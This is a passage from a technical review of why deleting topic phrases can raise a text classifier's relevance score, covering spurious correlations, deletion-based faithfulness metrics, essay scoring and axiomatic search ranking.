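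A topic term can count against the top relevance class even if the model has not learned a shortcut. In the medical study, mentioning the virus and the disease is enough to put a paper in the middle class, so the virus's name may well be stronger evidence for that class than for the top one. The result also depends on how the experimenter defines the score. When the topic terms are deleted, the probability that the paper is at least somewhat relevant, which combines the upper two classes, falls from 0.94 to 0.87, as expected. The probability of the top class alone rises, so an experimenter who tracked only that class would report inverted sensitivity from the same two runs.

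### Phrases under a negation or an exception

The words around a phrase can reverse what it contributes. Let $m$ be 1 if the phrase is present and $n$ be 1 if the sentence negates it or makes an exception of it. A simple score in log-odds with an interaction between them is

$$f = b + w_m m + w_n n + w_{mn}\, m n$$

Deleting the phrase sets $m$ to 0, so the deletion effect is $-(w_m + w_{mn} n)$. With $w_m = 1.0$ and $w_{mn} = -1.8$, the effect is −1.0 when the phrase is not negated and +0.8 when it is. The average over both kinds of sentence could be near zero even though both effects are strong.

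An abstract might contain the sentence "This review covers every tumour virus of mice except MMTV." The name shows that the review leaves out the virus of interest. If an experimenter replaces the name with a blank, a reader can no longer tell which virus is missing. The reader should now think it more likely that the review covers MMTV, so the relevance score ought to rise.

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, built an artificial task where the correct response to a deletion is known exactly. Each sequence of ten numbers is labelled 1 if its first two numbers match or it contains a 2, but not both. Removing the 2 changes the correct label from 0 to 1 if the first two numbers match, and from 1 to 0 if they don't. An experimenter who treated the 2 as evidence for label 1 would therefore find inverted sensitivity on sequences whose first two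 numbers match, even if the classifier made no mistakes.

A classifier might also lower the score whenever "no" or "except" appears near the virus's name, even if the word applies to something else. Deleting the name could then raise the score, just as it does in a classifier that interprets the sentence correctly. To tell the two classifiers apart, an experimenter has to keep the name and the negation and change what the negation applies to.

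Rewriting the context introduces other features that a model may handle badly. Joshi and colleagues showed this with natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They tested whether RoBERTa-large, an encoder model, relied on the words the two sentences shared. When the sentences shared most of their words but the second did not follow from the first, the model was right 93.6% of the time on one test set and 56.2% on another. The harder set also required the model to interpret constructions that were rare in its training data, so the lower score does not measure reliance on shared words alone.

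### When a reversed weight is spurious

In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) called a word's correlation with a label genuine if, other things being equal, one would expect the word to help determine the label. In film reviews, "Spielberg" correlates with positive labels because many of his films are well reviewed, but the correlation is not genuine, since replacing his name with another director's should not change whether a review is positive. To detect such words automatically, Wang and Culotta looked for sentences with very similar contexts but a different word in its place, and checked whether the label differed.

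A topic phrase is genuine by this standard because it counts under the labelling rule. So when deleting it raises the score, the reason is not that the phrase itself is a spurious feature, but the association that gave it a negative weight can still be spurious.

Joshi and colleagues make a further distinction that fits topic phrases well. They use two probabilities from the theory of causation. For a text with the label $y$ that consists of a feature $t$ and the remaining words $r$, the probability of necessity is

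$$PN = P(Y_{-t} \neq y \mid t, r, y)$$

Here $Y_{-t}$ is the label that the text would have had with something else in place of $t$. Similarly, $Y_{+t}$ is the label that a text without $t$ would have had with it. The probability of sufficiency applies to a text that has neither the feature nor the label, and is the chance that adding the feature would produce the label:

$$PS = P(Y_{+t} = y \mid \text{no } t, r, \text{not } y)$$

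A director's name is rarely necessary or sufficient for a label. The word "not" is often necessary but rarely sufficient, since its effect depends on what it negates. Similarly, replacing a virus's name with that of an unrelated virus usually makes a relevant paper irrelevant, but adding the original name to an arbitrary paper does not make it relevant.

A good classifier should therefore respond to the virus's name. Joshi and colleagues consider a model's dependence on a necessary feature a fault only when the model ignores the other features that must be combined with it. They also point out that changing the feature can show only whether it is necessary to the model's prediction. A deletion test has the same limit, so it can't show that a model relies too heavily on the name.

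Their definition of necessity is based on replacing a phrase with another word that fits the context, which is a harsher change than deleting it. A phrase can therefore be necessary in their sense even if the rest of the text makes up for its deletion.

None of these probabilities can be calculated from a table of counts like the one for M and E, because they depend on what the correct label would be if the text were different, which someone has to judge. To decide which features should get a high weight in training, *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective* (2024) uses a lower bound on the probability that a feature is both necessary and sufficient. A topic phrase that is necessary but far from sufficient would score low on this criterion.

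### How the data can create the reversal

A word can correlate with a label without influencing it. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three origins of the correlation. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Origin | What happens | How the virus's name could come to count against relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Label-generated feature | The label itself leaves a trace in the text | Curators add "excluded from MMTV review" to every record they reject |
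| Confounding | An unrecorded cause influences both the label and the wording | Papers on mouse genetics use the name often and rarely concern human cancer |
| Selection bias | Both the label and the wording influence which texts enter the data | A search finds every paper with the name, but other papers get in only if an earlier review cited them |

Selection bias can reverse a term's association with relevance even when every label is correct. This can happen in reviews, many of which combine a keyword search with papers from reference lists. Suppose that the literature contains 1,000 papers. Of the 200 that name the virus, 100 (50%) are relevant, and of the 800 that do not, 40 (5%) are, so the name is a strong sign of relevance. The reviewers' search finds all 200 papers with the name, and they add 50 without it from the reference lists of earlier reviews, including all 40 relevant ones.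 In their collection, 50% of the papers with the name are relevant, compared with 80% of those without it. A classifier trained on this collection that used only the name would show a deletion effect of +1.39 in log-odds.

Grunenwald and colleagues tested whether classifiers learn correlations of all three kinds. They used book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, and added cues or resampled the texts so that a cue went with the label in training and against it in the final test. The classifier was a single trainable layer on top of DistilBERT, a small encoder that they left unchanged. With a label-generated cue, the classifier given standard training identified helpful book reviews only 11.7% of the time in the final test, compared with about 50% for guessing. With selection bias, it was right 54.4% of the time.

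They compared standard training with invariant risk minimisation, which needs at least two training sets in which the cue has different strengths. The method minimises

$$\sum_e \left[ R^e(\Phi) + \lambda \left\| \nabla_{w \mid w=1} R^e(w \cdot \Phi) \right\|^2 \right]$$

where $R^e$ is the average error on training set $e$ and $\Phi$ gives the logits. The second term is large if multiplying all the logits by a number slightly different from 1 would reduce the error on one of the sets. This penalises a classifier that relies on a correlation whose strength differs between them. In the final test the method did better in all nine combinations of dataset and origin, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points. On data resembling the training sets it did worse by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the cue was equally strong in both training sets, the method had no advantage, because there was no difference to detect.

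Their test with actors' names is closer to a topic phrase, because the encoder has already learned what the names mean. They inserted Morgan Freeman's name mostly into positive film reviews and Adam Sandler's mostly into negative ones. After standard training, accuracy was 75.9% on unaltered reviews, 87.0% on reviews with the name that matched their sentiment and 57.4% on reviews with the other name. A strong invariance penalty narrowed the gap, with accuracy at 72.6% for matching names and 67.1% for mismatched ones, but accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 71.6%. Training a screening model to ignore an unstable correlation with the virus's name could reduce accuracy more, because the labelling rule depends on the name.

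These experiments show that a simple classifier readily learns correlations of every origin listed in the table. They do not show that topic phrases acquire negative weights in this way, because none of the planted cues was a phrase that counted towards relevance under the labelling rule. The most informative way to check a suspected case is to compare results with those from a classifier trained on a collection that reviewers assembled differently. A classifier trained only on papers from the keyword search should not learn the reversal in the selection example, but deleting the name from "every tumour virus of mice except MMTV" should still raise the score.

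## Deletion experiments on trained text classifiers

Between 2018 and 2021, several research groups deleted words from texts in bulk to find out how many words a model needs or to evaluate methods for identifying the important ones. None set out to measure inverted sensitivity, but their experiments show that trained models can become more confident after losing most of their input. They also show that the choice of which words to delete and the scoring formula can create or hide such increases. Most of the models were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, or classifiers built on BERT, so the figures are not estimates for current systems.

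### Input reduction

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, started from a common definition of a word's importance. If $f(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the model's original answer $y$, the importance of the word $x_i$ is the fall in that probability when the word is removed:

$$g(x_i) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

For a text that the model labels relevant, this is the deletion effect with its sign reversed. Input reduction applies the definition repeatedly:

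1. Calculate the importance of every word in the text.
2. Remove the word with the lowest value.
3. Run the model on what remains and calculate the values again.
4. Continue for as long as the model gives its original answer.

To save time, Feng and colleagues estimated the values from gradients, which measure how much the output changes when a word's vector changes slightly. They reported that this method selected the same words as deleting them one at a time. They also explored up to five candidate deletions at each step to find the shortest possible remnant.

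They used three tasks. In SQuAD, a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph. In SNLI, it decides whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), contradicts it or does neither (neutral). In VQA, it answers a question about a picture. They shortened only the question or the hypothesis. For each task, they took 200 examples that the model had answered correctly and gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another.

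| Task | Average words left | Human score on originals | Human score on remnants | Model's confidence after reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 2.27 | 80.58 | 31.72 | Slightly lower |
| SNLI, entailment | 1.50 (all SNLI) | 76.40 | 27.66 | Slightly lower (all SNLI) |
| SNLI, neutral | | 55.40 | 52.66 | |
| SNLI, contradiction | | 76.20 | 60.60 | |
| VQA | 2.30 | 76.11 | 40.60 | Higher |

The human scores are percentages of correct answers, except on SQuAD, where they measure overlap with the correct answer. The model's accuracy is the same on the remnants as on the originals, because the procedure keeps the model's answer unchanged. In one SQuAD example, the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model's confidence in the correct answer rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

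When workers chose between a remnant and a version of the same length with words removed at random, they preferred the remnant 42% to 62% of the time, depending on the task, so the remnants looked almost random to them. Human accuracy barely fell on neutral pairs, perhaps because "neutral" is a reasonable answer when a hypothesis has almost no content.

### Why the least important words are a special selection

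Input reduction deletes the word with the lowest importance value for the model. That value is often negative, which means that removing the word makes the model more confident. The procedure therefore favors deletions that raise confidence, and it does not test what happens when an experimenter deletes the topic terms.

Suppose a question has 12 words, and deleting any one of them shifts the model's confidence at random, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.02. The largest of 12 such shifts averages about +0.033, so the first deletion would usually raise confidence even if no word had a special role. The stopping rule tends to lower confidence, because deletion continues until the answer is about to change. A final confidence close to the original is the net result of both, so it is weak evidence about the sign of any particular word's effect.

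In one published example, though, the first word deleted is a topic word. The paragraph says where two American football teams, the Panthers and the Broncos, practised before the Super Bowl, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The model ranked "Broncos" as the least important word, so it was deleted first. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, and the paragraph contains a possible answer for each. The model's confidence should therefore have fallen a long way, but it rose from 0.90 to 0.92 for the start of the answer and fell from 0.89 to 0.88 for the end. These changes are too small to call a clear inversion. Confidence was still high when the question had been cut to "Where did practice Super?" and dropped, to 0.40 for the start and 0.50 for the end, only when "Where" was deleted too.

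Feng and colleagues blamed overconfidence. Training rewards a model for giving high probabilities to correct answers on ordinary text, but doesn't teach it to be unsure about fragments. To check whether the model had trained for too long, they tested versions saved earlier in training and found similar results. When they fed a different model 50 remnants from each SNLI class, it gave the same answers as the first model 81.3% of the time. This suggests that the answers depend on something both models learned from the data, and not just on an accident in one of them.

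They also found that deleting one word can abruptly change the importance of another. In a question about which company won free advertising, "advertisement" was the most important word at the second step and, after one other word was deleted, the least important at the third. The same could happen in abstract screening. Deleting a topic phrase from a full abstract shows the phrase's effect only in that full abstract, and the effect might be different if an unrelated phrase were deleted first.

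### Training a model to be unsure about remnants

To repair the fault, Feng and colleagues generated remnants for the whole training set and trained the models further on two goals at once:

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \log f(y \mid x) + \lambda \sum_{\tilde{x}} H\big(f(\cdot \mid \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first sum rewards correct answers on ordinary examples. The second rewards high entropy $H$ on the remnants $\tilde{x}$, meaning probability spread evenly over the possible answers. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two.

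Accuracy on ordinary examples hardly changed (77.41 to 78.03 on SQuAD, 85.71 to 85.72 on SNLI and 61.61 to 61.54 on VQA). Input reduction now stopped earlier, leaving 4.97 words on SQuAD, 2.20 on SNLI and 2.87 on VQA. People scored higher on the new reduced inputs for SQuAD (31.72 to 51.61) and VQA (40.60 to 51.85), but slightly lower on those for neutral SNLI pairs (52.66 to 50.50). Training on randomly shortened texts of the same length produced no such improvement.

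Deletion reduced the question "Who did the Broncos defeat in the AFC Championship game?" to "Who the defeat the" before the repair and to "Who Broncos defeat AFC Championship game" afterwards, so the repaired model at least depended on the topic words.

The repair would not necessarily prevent inverted sensitivity in a relevance classifier. With two classes, maximum entropy means a score of 0.5. When a model trained this way receives a stripped text, its score should move towards 0.5, falling for an abstract that started at 0.90 but rising for one that started at 0.10. Deleting topic phrases from an abstract that mentions the topic only in passing could therefore raise its score.

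### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Input reduction deletes the words that seem not to matter. A benchmark by DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, does the opposite. It has seven datasets in which people marked the passages that support each label, known as rationales, and it includes two measures of whether a rationale offered by a model really influenced its prediction. Let $\hat{y}$ be the class that the model predicts from the full text $x$, and $r$ the words offered as the reason:

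$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid r)$$

Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when only the rationale is deleted, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when everything except the rationale is deleted, so a low value is good. Negative comprehensiveness means the probability rose when the rationale was deleted, which DeYoung and colleagues call counter-intuitive if those words really were the reason for the prediction.

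They calculated both measures for words ranked by attention, gradients and LIME, with a random ranking as the baseline. Attention ranks words by weights inside the model, gradients by the output's sensitivity to each word, and LIME by a simple model fitted to predictions on many altered copies of the text. For each ranking, they took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results.

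The only negative comprehensiveness values in their results come from Evidence Inference, a dataset of articles about clinical trials. The model has to decide whether a treatment significantly increased an outcome, significantly decreased it, or made no significant difference.

| Ranking of words | Agreement with human marks | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.506 | −0.002 | −0.023 |
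| Gradients | 0.016 | 0.046 | −0.138 |
| LIME | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.128 |
| Random | 0.014 | −0.001 | −0.026 |

Agreement with human marks is measured on a scale from 0 to 1. The two negative values for comprehensiveness are so small that they amount to no average effect, though large rises and falls on individual articles may be cancelling out.

In the attention row, the top-ranked words overlapped far more with the words people had marked than those from any other ranking did, yet deleting them changed the prediction no more than deleting words at random. A reader would need those words to answer the question, but the model apparently did not use them much, which may explain its poor F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.429.

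Several sufficiency values are clearly negative. With gradients, the model was on average 0.138 more confident when it received only the selected words than when it received the whole article. LIME's values were also negative on two other datasets, at −0.154 and −0.079. In these cases, deleting at least half the text raised confidence. Feng and colleagues found that short fragments can also make a model overconfident, so the deleted words were not necessarily evidence against the predicted class.

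Where the models did well, deleting highly ranked words lowered the predicted class's probability more than deleting random words did. On film reviews, where the F1 score was 0.970, comprehensiveness was 0.187 for words ranked by LIME and 0.058 for random words. On e-SNLI, a version of SNLI with human rationales, the two values were 0.437 and 0.081. These averages are evidence that inversion is not the usual result of deleting words a good classifier relies on. But the ranking methods chose words that seemed to support the prediction, so they would rarely have chosen a topic phrase that counted against it.

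### How clipping hides a rise

Later work often uses a normalised form of comprehensiveness. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, give a formula that comes to

$$\frac{\max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid x \setminus r)\right)}{\max\left(0,\; p(\hat{y} \mid x) - p(\hat{y} \mid \text{blank})\right)}$$

The measure divides the fall in probability when the rationale is deleted by the fall when a blank input replaces the whole text. If deleting the rationale lowers the probability from 0.80 to 0.60 and blanking the text lowers it from 0.80 to 0.40, the result is 0.20/0.40, or 0.5. Dividing by the second fall makes it easier to compare models with different levels of confidence.

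The maximum in the numerator replaces every negative value with zero. Three invented deletions of a topic phrase from texts with two possible labels show what becomes of a rise in the relevance score:

| Predicted label | Relevance score before and after | Deletion effect | Comprehensiveness | Clipped value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 0.80 to 0.60 | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.20 |
| Relevant | 0.80 to 0.95 | +0.15 | −0.15 | 0 |
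| Irrelevant | 0.30 to 0.45 | +0.15 | +0.15 | 0.15 |

In the second row, clipping makes a strong inversion look the same as no effect. In the third, the inversion remains as a positive number, but this makes the phrase look like a good explanation for the label "irrelevant". Whichever label the model predicted, nobody could recognise inverted sensitivity from the clipped values alone.

Clipping also biases averages. If the effect of deleting a phrase is pure noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average change is zero, but the average clipped fall is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.05$, a phrase that makes no difference on average would appear to support the prediction by 0.02. An experimenter interested in the sign of the effect therefore needs the unclipped values, preferably for each text.

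### Deleting the words that people marked

Human rationales are closer to topic phrases than words chosen by a ranking method are, because people mark the words that bear on the correct label. *ERASER* uses these rationales as a standard for judging the rankings. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) reports that they do not necessarily score well on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. This makes explanations harder to grade, since one that matches the human rationale may score poorly on the other two measures.

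Human rationales are often incomplete. DeYoung and colleagues note that annotators usually marked enough text to justify the label, but not always all the text that supports it. If three sentences in a review support a negative label and the annotator marked only one, deleting it leaves two that still support the label. The team collected complete markings for some of the datasets to deal with this.

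*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* points out that the comprehensiveness score also depends on the model. A low score for a human rationale can therefore mean either that the text repeats itself or that the model relies on a spurious feature outside the marked words.

### Essay scores after deletion

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, tested models that grade school essays. Rubrics reward content that answers the question, so even though a grade is not a relevance label, words from the question's topic should usually raise it, or at least not lower it.

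The team trained three models on a public set of essays that answer eight questions. SkipFlow tracks how a text develops, MANN compares an essay with stored examples of each grade, and the third model is based on BERT. The team ranked the words in each essay by integrated gradients, a method that divides the essay's score among its words, and then deleted words from the bottom of the ranking.

The BERT model kept at least 95% of its original agreement with human graders even when essays lost a quarter of their words. The other two models tolerated larger deletions. MANN's scores changed by less than 1% when essays lost 40% of their words, but in an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, deleting about as many words lowered the same model's scores by 20%. Which words are deleted evidently matters a great deal, and a ranking that puts words with negative contributions at the bottom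 favours deletions that do no damage.

In one example, the team kept only the top 40% of an essay's words and shuffled them. SkipFlow's score rose from 25 to 26 out of 30 and the BERT model's from 4 to 5, while MANN's fell from 16 to 15. These changes are small for such a drastic edit, and one essay isn't enough to tell which direction is more common. The main results don't give the share of essays whose scores rose, because they measure agreement with human graders, which can stay the same whether individual scores rise or fall. Two language testing experts reviewed samples of the altered essays and agreed that the scores should have fallen.

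The contributions of individual words are more suggestive. One essay question was whether libraries should remove offensive books, music and other materials from their shelves. The words that lowered MANN's scores most included "shelf", "shelves", "libraries" and "music". For SkipFlow, "books" and "magazines" counted against one essay wherever they appeared, while "materials" and "censored" counted in its favour. Perhaps weaker essays repeat more of the question's wording, which would make these words signs of a low grade even though they are on topic.

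Integrated gradients compare the essay with a blank text and follow the model's response along the path between them, so a word's negative contribution does not measure the effect of deleting that word from the finished essay, which could be different. The lists of negative words include "i", "by" and "a", and in MANN the same word could contribute positively to one essay's score and negatively to another's. Singla and colleagues found no pattern in which words had negative contributions in SkipFlow.

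They also mention press reports that the grading system used in Utah gave students lower scores for including keywords from the question and higher scores for unrelated content. If the reports are accurate, this is a practical example of inverted sensitivity, but a complaint about a deployed system is much weaker evidence than a controlled deletion experiment.

### Topic information that survives masking

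Deleting a single phrase may change little because the rest of the text still indicates the topic. In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (2025), Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues measured how much masking it takes to obscure the scientific field of an abstract. They fed abstracts from six fields, including physics, mathematics and biology, to language models and recorded the hidden state, the vector a model has computed when it reaches the last token. For each of the 15 pairs of fields, they checked whether a flat boundary could separate the two groups of vectors.

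The masking test used the final layers of Mistral-24B and Llama 3.1-8B. It masked every word whose frequency in general English fell below a threshold, on the assumption that rare words tend to be technical. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being fully separable at a threshold of 10%. Most other pairs remained highly separable up to thresholds of 50% to 60%.

These percentages refer to the frequency scale, not to the share of words masked. In one published example, an abstract about a machine learning technique, the 10% threshold masked only the word "Markovity". At 50%, Saglam and colleagues thought a reader could still recognise the abstract as technical but could no longer identify its field.

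They concluded that information about the field is spread over sentence structure and common academic phrasing, not just a few keywords. That is plausible, but the masks could also have carried information about the field. If biology abstracts contain more rare words than mathematics abstracts, they also contain more masks, and a classifier could separate the two by counting them.

The test also shows only what information the hidden states contain, which may differ from what the model would use to answer a question about relevance. Distinguishing physics from biology is much easier than deciding whether a paper gives evidence about a particular virus and cancer, since common phrasing may reveal that an abstract is about biology but will not identify the virus.

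Even so, the more redundant a phrase is with the rest of an abstract, the more easily a small disturbance from deleting it, such as a broken sentence, can determine the sign of the measured effect.

### The objection that a text with a hole is unnatural

All these experiments test a model on texts unlike those it was trained on. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, examined why this matters. They argued that if a single trained model's prediction changes when words are removed, the removal plainly caused the change. They were therefore unconvinced by the usual complaint that one cannot tell whether the prediction changed because information was lost or because the text looked strange.

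Their own objection is that an importance score may not reflect what the model learned about a word from its training data, as people expect it to. If the altered text is unlike anything in that data, the prediction depends partly on the random numbers training started from and on technical settings.

They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. Masking a word leaves only the mask, an input the classifier never saw in training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it scores "good" at 0.95, "adequate" at 0.60 and the mask at 0.70. Masking "good" then lowers the score by 0.25, but masking "adequate" raises it by 0.10. If another training run had put the mask at 0.40, masking "adequate" would have lowered the score by 0.20, even though the classifier had learned the same thing about the word. Only its arbitrary response to the mask would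 have changed.

This objection affects the inference that the model had treated the phrase as evidence against relevance, but not the observation that the score rose. Dawood and colleagues needed that inference when they masked phrases about the virus.

Hase and colleagues proposed training models on texts with missing words so that such inputs would be familiar. For every training example, they added a copy with the same label that kept only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. They also compared ways of removing words, such as cutting them out, replacing them with a special token or hiding them from the model's attention mechanism. Some of these methods produced inputs closer to the training data than others did, but training on the shortened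 copies helped far more.

Their remedy trains a model on the copies to keep its answer when most words are gone, while the one by Feng and colleagues trains a model for high entropy, so that it makes less confident predictions when only a few words are left. Either kind of training would influence how deleting a topic phrase changes the score, so results from a retrained classifier may not apply to the original. Users of a commercial model usually can't retrain it in this way.

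Instead of deleting a word, Zhao and Aletras set a random part of its vector to zero, and a larger part if an explanation method had ranked the word as important. Real explanations then scored higher than random ones on comprehensiveness 52.9% of the time, compared with 39.4% for ordinary deletion. Their version of comprehensiveness still clips negative values to zero, and it requires access to the model's word vectors.

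### Filling the hole with likely words

Another answer to the objection is to replace the missing word with words that fit the sentence. Kim and colleagues proposed this in 2020 under the name input marginalisation. BERT suggests replacements $w$ for the missing word, the classifier scores the text with each of them, and the scores are averaged according to how likely BERT considers each replacement. As a deletion effect in log-odds, the result is

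$$\Delta = \text{log-odds}\Big(\sum_w p(w \mid x \setminus t)\, s(x \text{ with } w \text{ for } t)\Big) - \text{log-odds}\big(s(x)\big)$$

where $t$ is the original word and $s$ is the classifier's score. Every text that the classifier scores is then complete and fairly natural.

*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) found a flaw in this method. When the context makes a word easy to guess, BERT mostly puts the same word back, so the measured effect is close to zero however much the classifier depends on that word. In a sentence about "hot air balloons", each of the three words is almost certain given the other two, so all three seemed unimportant, and their scores stayed near zero even when the researchers scrambled the classifier's final layer. The problem is common, since BERT guessed the missing word correctly in about 49% to 65% of cases, depending on the dataset.

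The names of topics are often easy to guess as well. Suppose a classifier gives an abstract a relevance score of 0.60 with its topic word and 0.90 with any other word in its place. If BERT restores the topic word with a probability of 0.95, the average score is

$$0.95 \times 0.60 + 0.05 \times 0.90 = 0.615$$

The deletion effect in log-odds is then only +0.06, although using the other words alone would give +1.79. Infilling would hide this strong inversion because the context made the topic obvious.

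Pham and colleagues also argued that the original evidence for input marginalisation was biased. Kim and colleagues had judged it by replacing important words with BERT's suggestions, which is nearly how the method itself works. By that measure, it beat three simpler methods that delete a word or put a fixed token in its place. When Pham and colleagues judged the same methods by plain deletion, input marginalisation came last. For a fairer test, they then removed from the training data the words each method ranked highest and trained new classifiers. Input marginalisation was significantly worse than plain deletion in one of six comparisons and not significantly different in the other five.

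They also questioned whether single deletions are unnatural enough to need a remedy. They measured how many percentage points of accuracy classifiers based on BERT lost on short film reviews (SST), on e-SNLI and on MultiRC, a set of questions about longer passages:

| Change to the text | SST | e-SNLI | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word deleted | 3.52 | 4.92 | 1.10 |
| One word replaced by BERT | 2.20 | 4.86 | 0.24 |
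| Many words deleted (about half) | 16.38 | 25.74 | 17.85 |

The objection is therefore strong against experiments that delete half a text or more, such as input reduction and the sufficiency measure, and much weaker against those that remove one word. For large deletions, Pham and colleagues found that infilling slightly but consistently improved LIME when they judged it by retraining, but not when they compared its rankings with human marks.

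Single deletions can still cause problems in a search for inverted sensitivity, even when they reduce accuracy only slightly. MultiRC passages average about 300 tokens, roughly the length of an abstract. If accuracy falls by 1.10 points, at least 1.1% of the deletions changed the label. At that rate, an experimenter who deletes each of 60 phrases in turn would find about two changed labels for every three abstracts. Deleting every occurrence of a multiword phrase, as in the medical study, probably disturbs the text more than deleting one word.

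Infilling can also change what the text is about. Deleting a virus's name tests whether the classifier can classify the text without it, but if BERT replaces the name with that of another virus, the experiment tests whether the classifier distinguishes the two viruses.

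## Evidence from search ranking and LLM relevance judges

An experimenter can call a deletion effect inverted only if they know which way the score should have moved. For search, Fang, Tao and Zhai set out general rules in 2004 for how any sensible ranking function should respond to changes in a document. A search system scores each document against a user's query and sorts the documents by score, so query terms play roughly the role of topic phrases. The comparison is imperfect because a document is relevant if it answers the query, and it can repeat the query's words without answering it.

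### The axioms

Researchers call these rules axioms. Under TFC1, a term-frequency axiom, the document with more occurrences of a query term should score higher when two documents are the same length. For the query "MMTV", a 200-word abstract that names the virus three times should score higher than a 200-word abstract that names it once.

Under TFC2, each further occurrence of a term should also raise the score by less than the one before. The score difference between abstracts with one and two mentions should be larger than the difference between abstracts with two and three.

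Under LNC1, a length constraint, adding words that are not in the query should not raise the score. For example, an abstract with an extra sentence about the hospital's car park should not outrank the same abstract without it.

TFC1 compares documents of equal length, so it covers replacing a query term with a filler word. Deleting the term also shortens the document, which by LNC1 should help it. The two effects can be seen in BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by counting words. With common settings, the score is

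$$\sum_q w_q\, \frac{2.2\, n_q}{n_q + 1.2\,(0.25 + 0.75\, L/\bar{L})}$$

where $n_q$ is the number of times the term $q$ occurs, $w_q$ is a weight that is higher for rarer terms, $L$ is the document's length and $\bar{L}$ is the average length. Suppose an abstract of average length, 100 words, contains a common query word (weight 0.5) ten times and a rare one (weight 5) once. Its score is 5.982. Deleting one of the ten mentions raises it to 5.992, because the tenth mention added almost nothing and the single rare word now counts for slightly more in a shorter text. BM25 learns nothing from labelled examples, so this small positive deletion effect cannot come from a learned shortcut.

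### Training a ranker to obey

Rosset, Mitra and colleagues (2019), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Regularizing Neural Ranking Models*, wrote a rule for deletion itself: if every occurrence of a query term disappears, the document should become less relevant. They added this rule to the training of CKNRM, a neural ranker that matches short sequences of words in the query and the document. For a query $q$, a document $x$ and a deleted term $t$, the ranker incurs the penalty

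$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; \mu + s(q, x \setminus t) - s(q, x)\big)$$

The deletion effect is the difference between the two scores. The penalty is zero only if deletion lowers the score by at least the margin $\mu$, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the labelled examples. Similar penalties covered adding query terms, which should raise the score, and adding random words, which should lower it.

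The team trained on 10,000 queries from MS MARCO, a large collection of search questions and answer passages, and measured the results by mean reciprocal rank. On a 0–100 scale, a ranker gets 100 for a query if the first relevant passage is in first place and 50 if it is in second.

| Training | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Labelled examples only | 15.36 |
| With the deletion rule | 18.38 |
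| With the rule for adding query terms | 19.56 |
| With the rule for adding random words | 11.47 |
| With all the rules | 19.95 |

The deletion rule helped, so the ranker had probably not learned it fully from 10,000 queries. With all of MS MARCO, the full set of rules improved the ranking by only about 3%, which suggests that rankers learn most of the same behaviour from enough labelled data. Rosset and colleagues did not report how often the rankers broke each rule before or after the extra training, and could not explain why the rule about random words made the ranking worse when used alone.

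### How often neural rankers break the rules

*ABNIRML* (MacAvaney, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) tested a range of rankers on passages that people had graded for relevance to 43 queries. In the table below, BERT and T5 are language models fine-tuned for ranking on MS MARCO. T5's score for a passage is based on how likely the model is to generate "true" instead of "false", much as a prompted classifier chooses between "yes" and "no". EPIC builds on BERT but encodes the query and the passage separately to save time.

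Each test compares two passages. The result is +1 if the ranker scores the altered passage clearly higher, −1 if it scores it clearly lower, and 0 if the difference is probably too small to change the ranking. MacAvaney and colleagues set the threshold for a clear difference at the median score gap between neighbouring results in each ranker's top ten. The table shows averages over all pairs.

| Difference between the passages | Direction under the axioms | BM25 | EPIC | BERT | T5 |
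|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More query terms, same length | Up | +1.00 | +0.58 | +0.54 | +0.52 |
| Longer, same number of each query term | Down | −0.14 | +0.03 | −0.09 | +0.13 |
| Likely search queries added at the end | Up, if they match the query | +0.33 | −0.19 | −0.22 | −0.47 |
| Sentence from an irrelevant passage added at the end | Down | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.24 | +0.43 |
| Stop words and punctuation removed | None | 0.00 | −0.94 | +0.18 | −0.83 |

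The first two rows compare different passages from the collection, and the others compare a passage with an edited copy. BERT's average of +0.54 is the share of pairs in which it scored the passage with more query terms higher, minus the share in which it scored that passage lower. The two shares can total at most 100%, so BERT clearly favoured the passage with fewer query terms in at most 23% of pairs. The limit is 21% for EPIC and 24% for T5.

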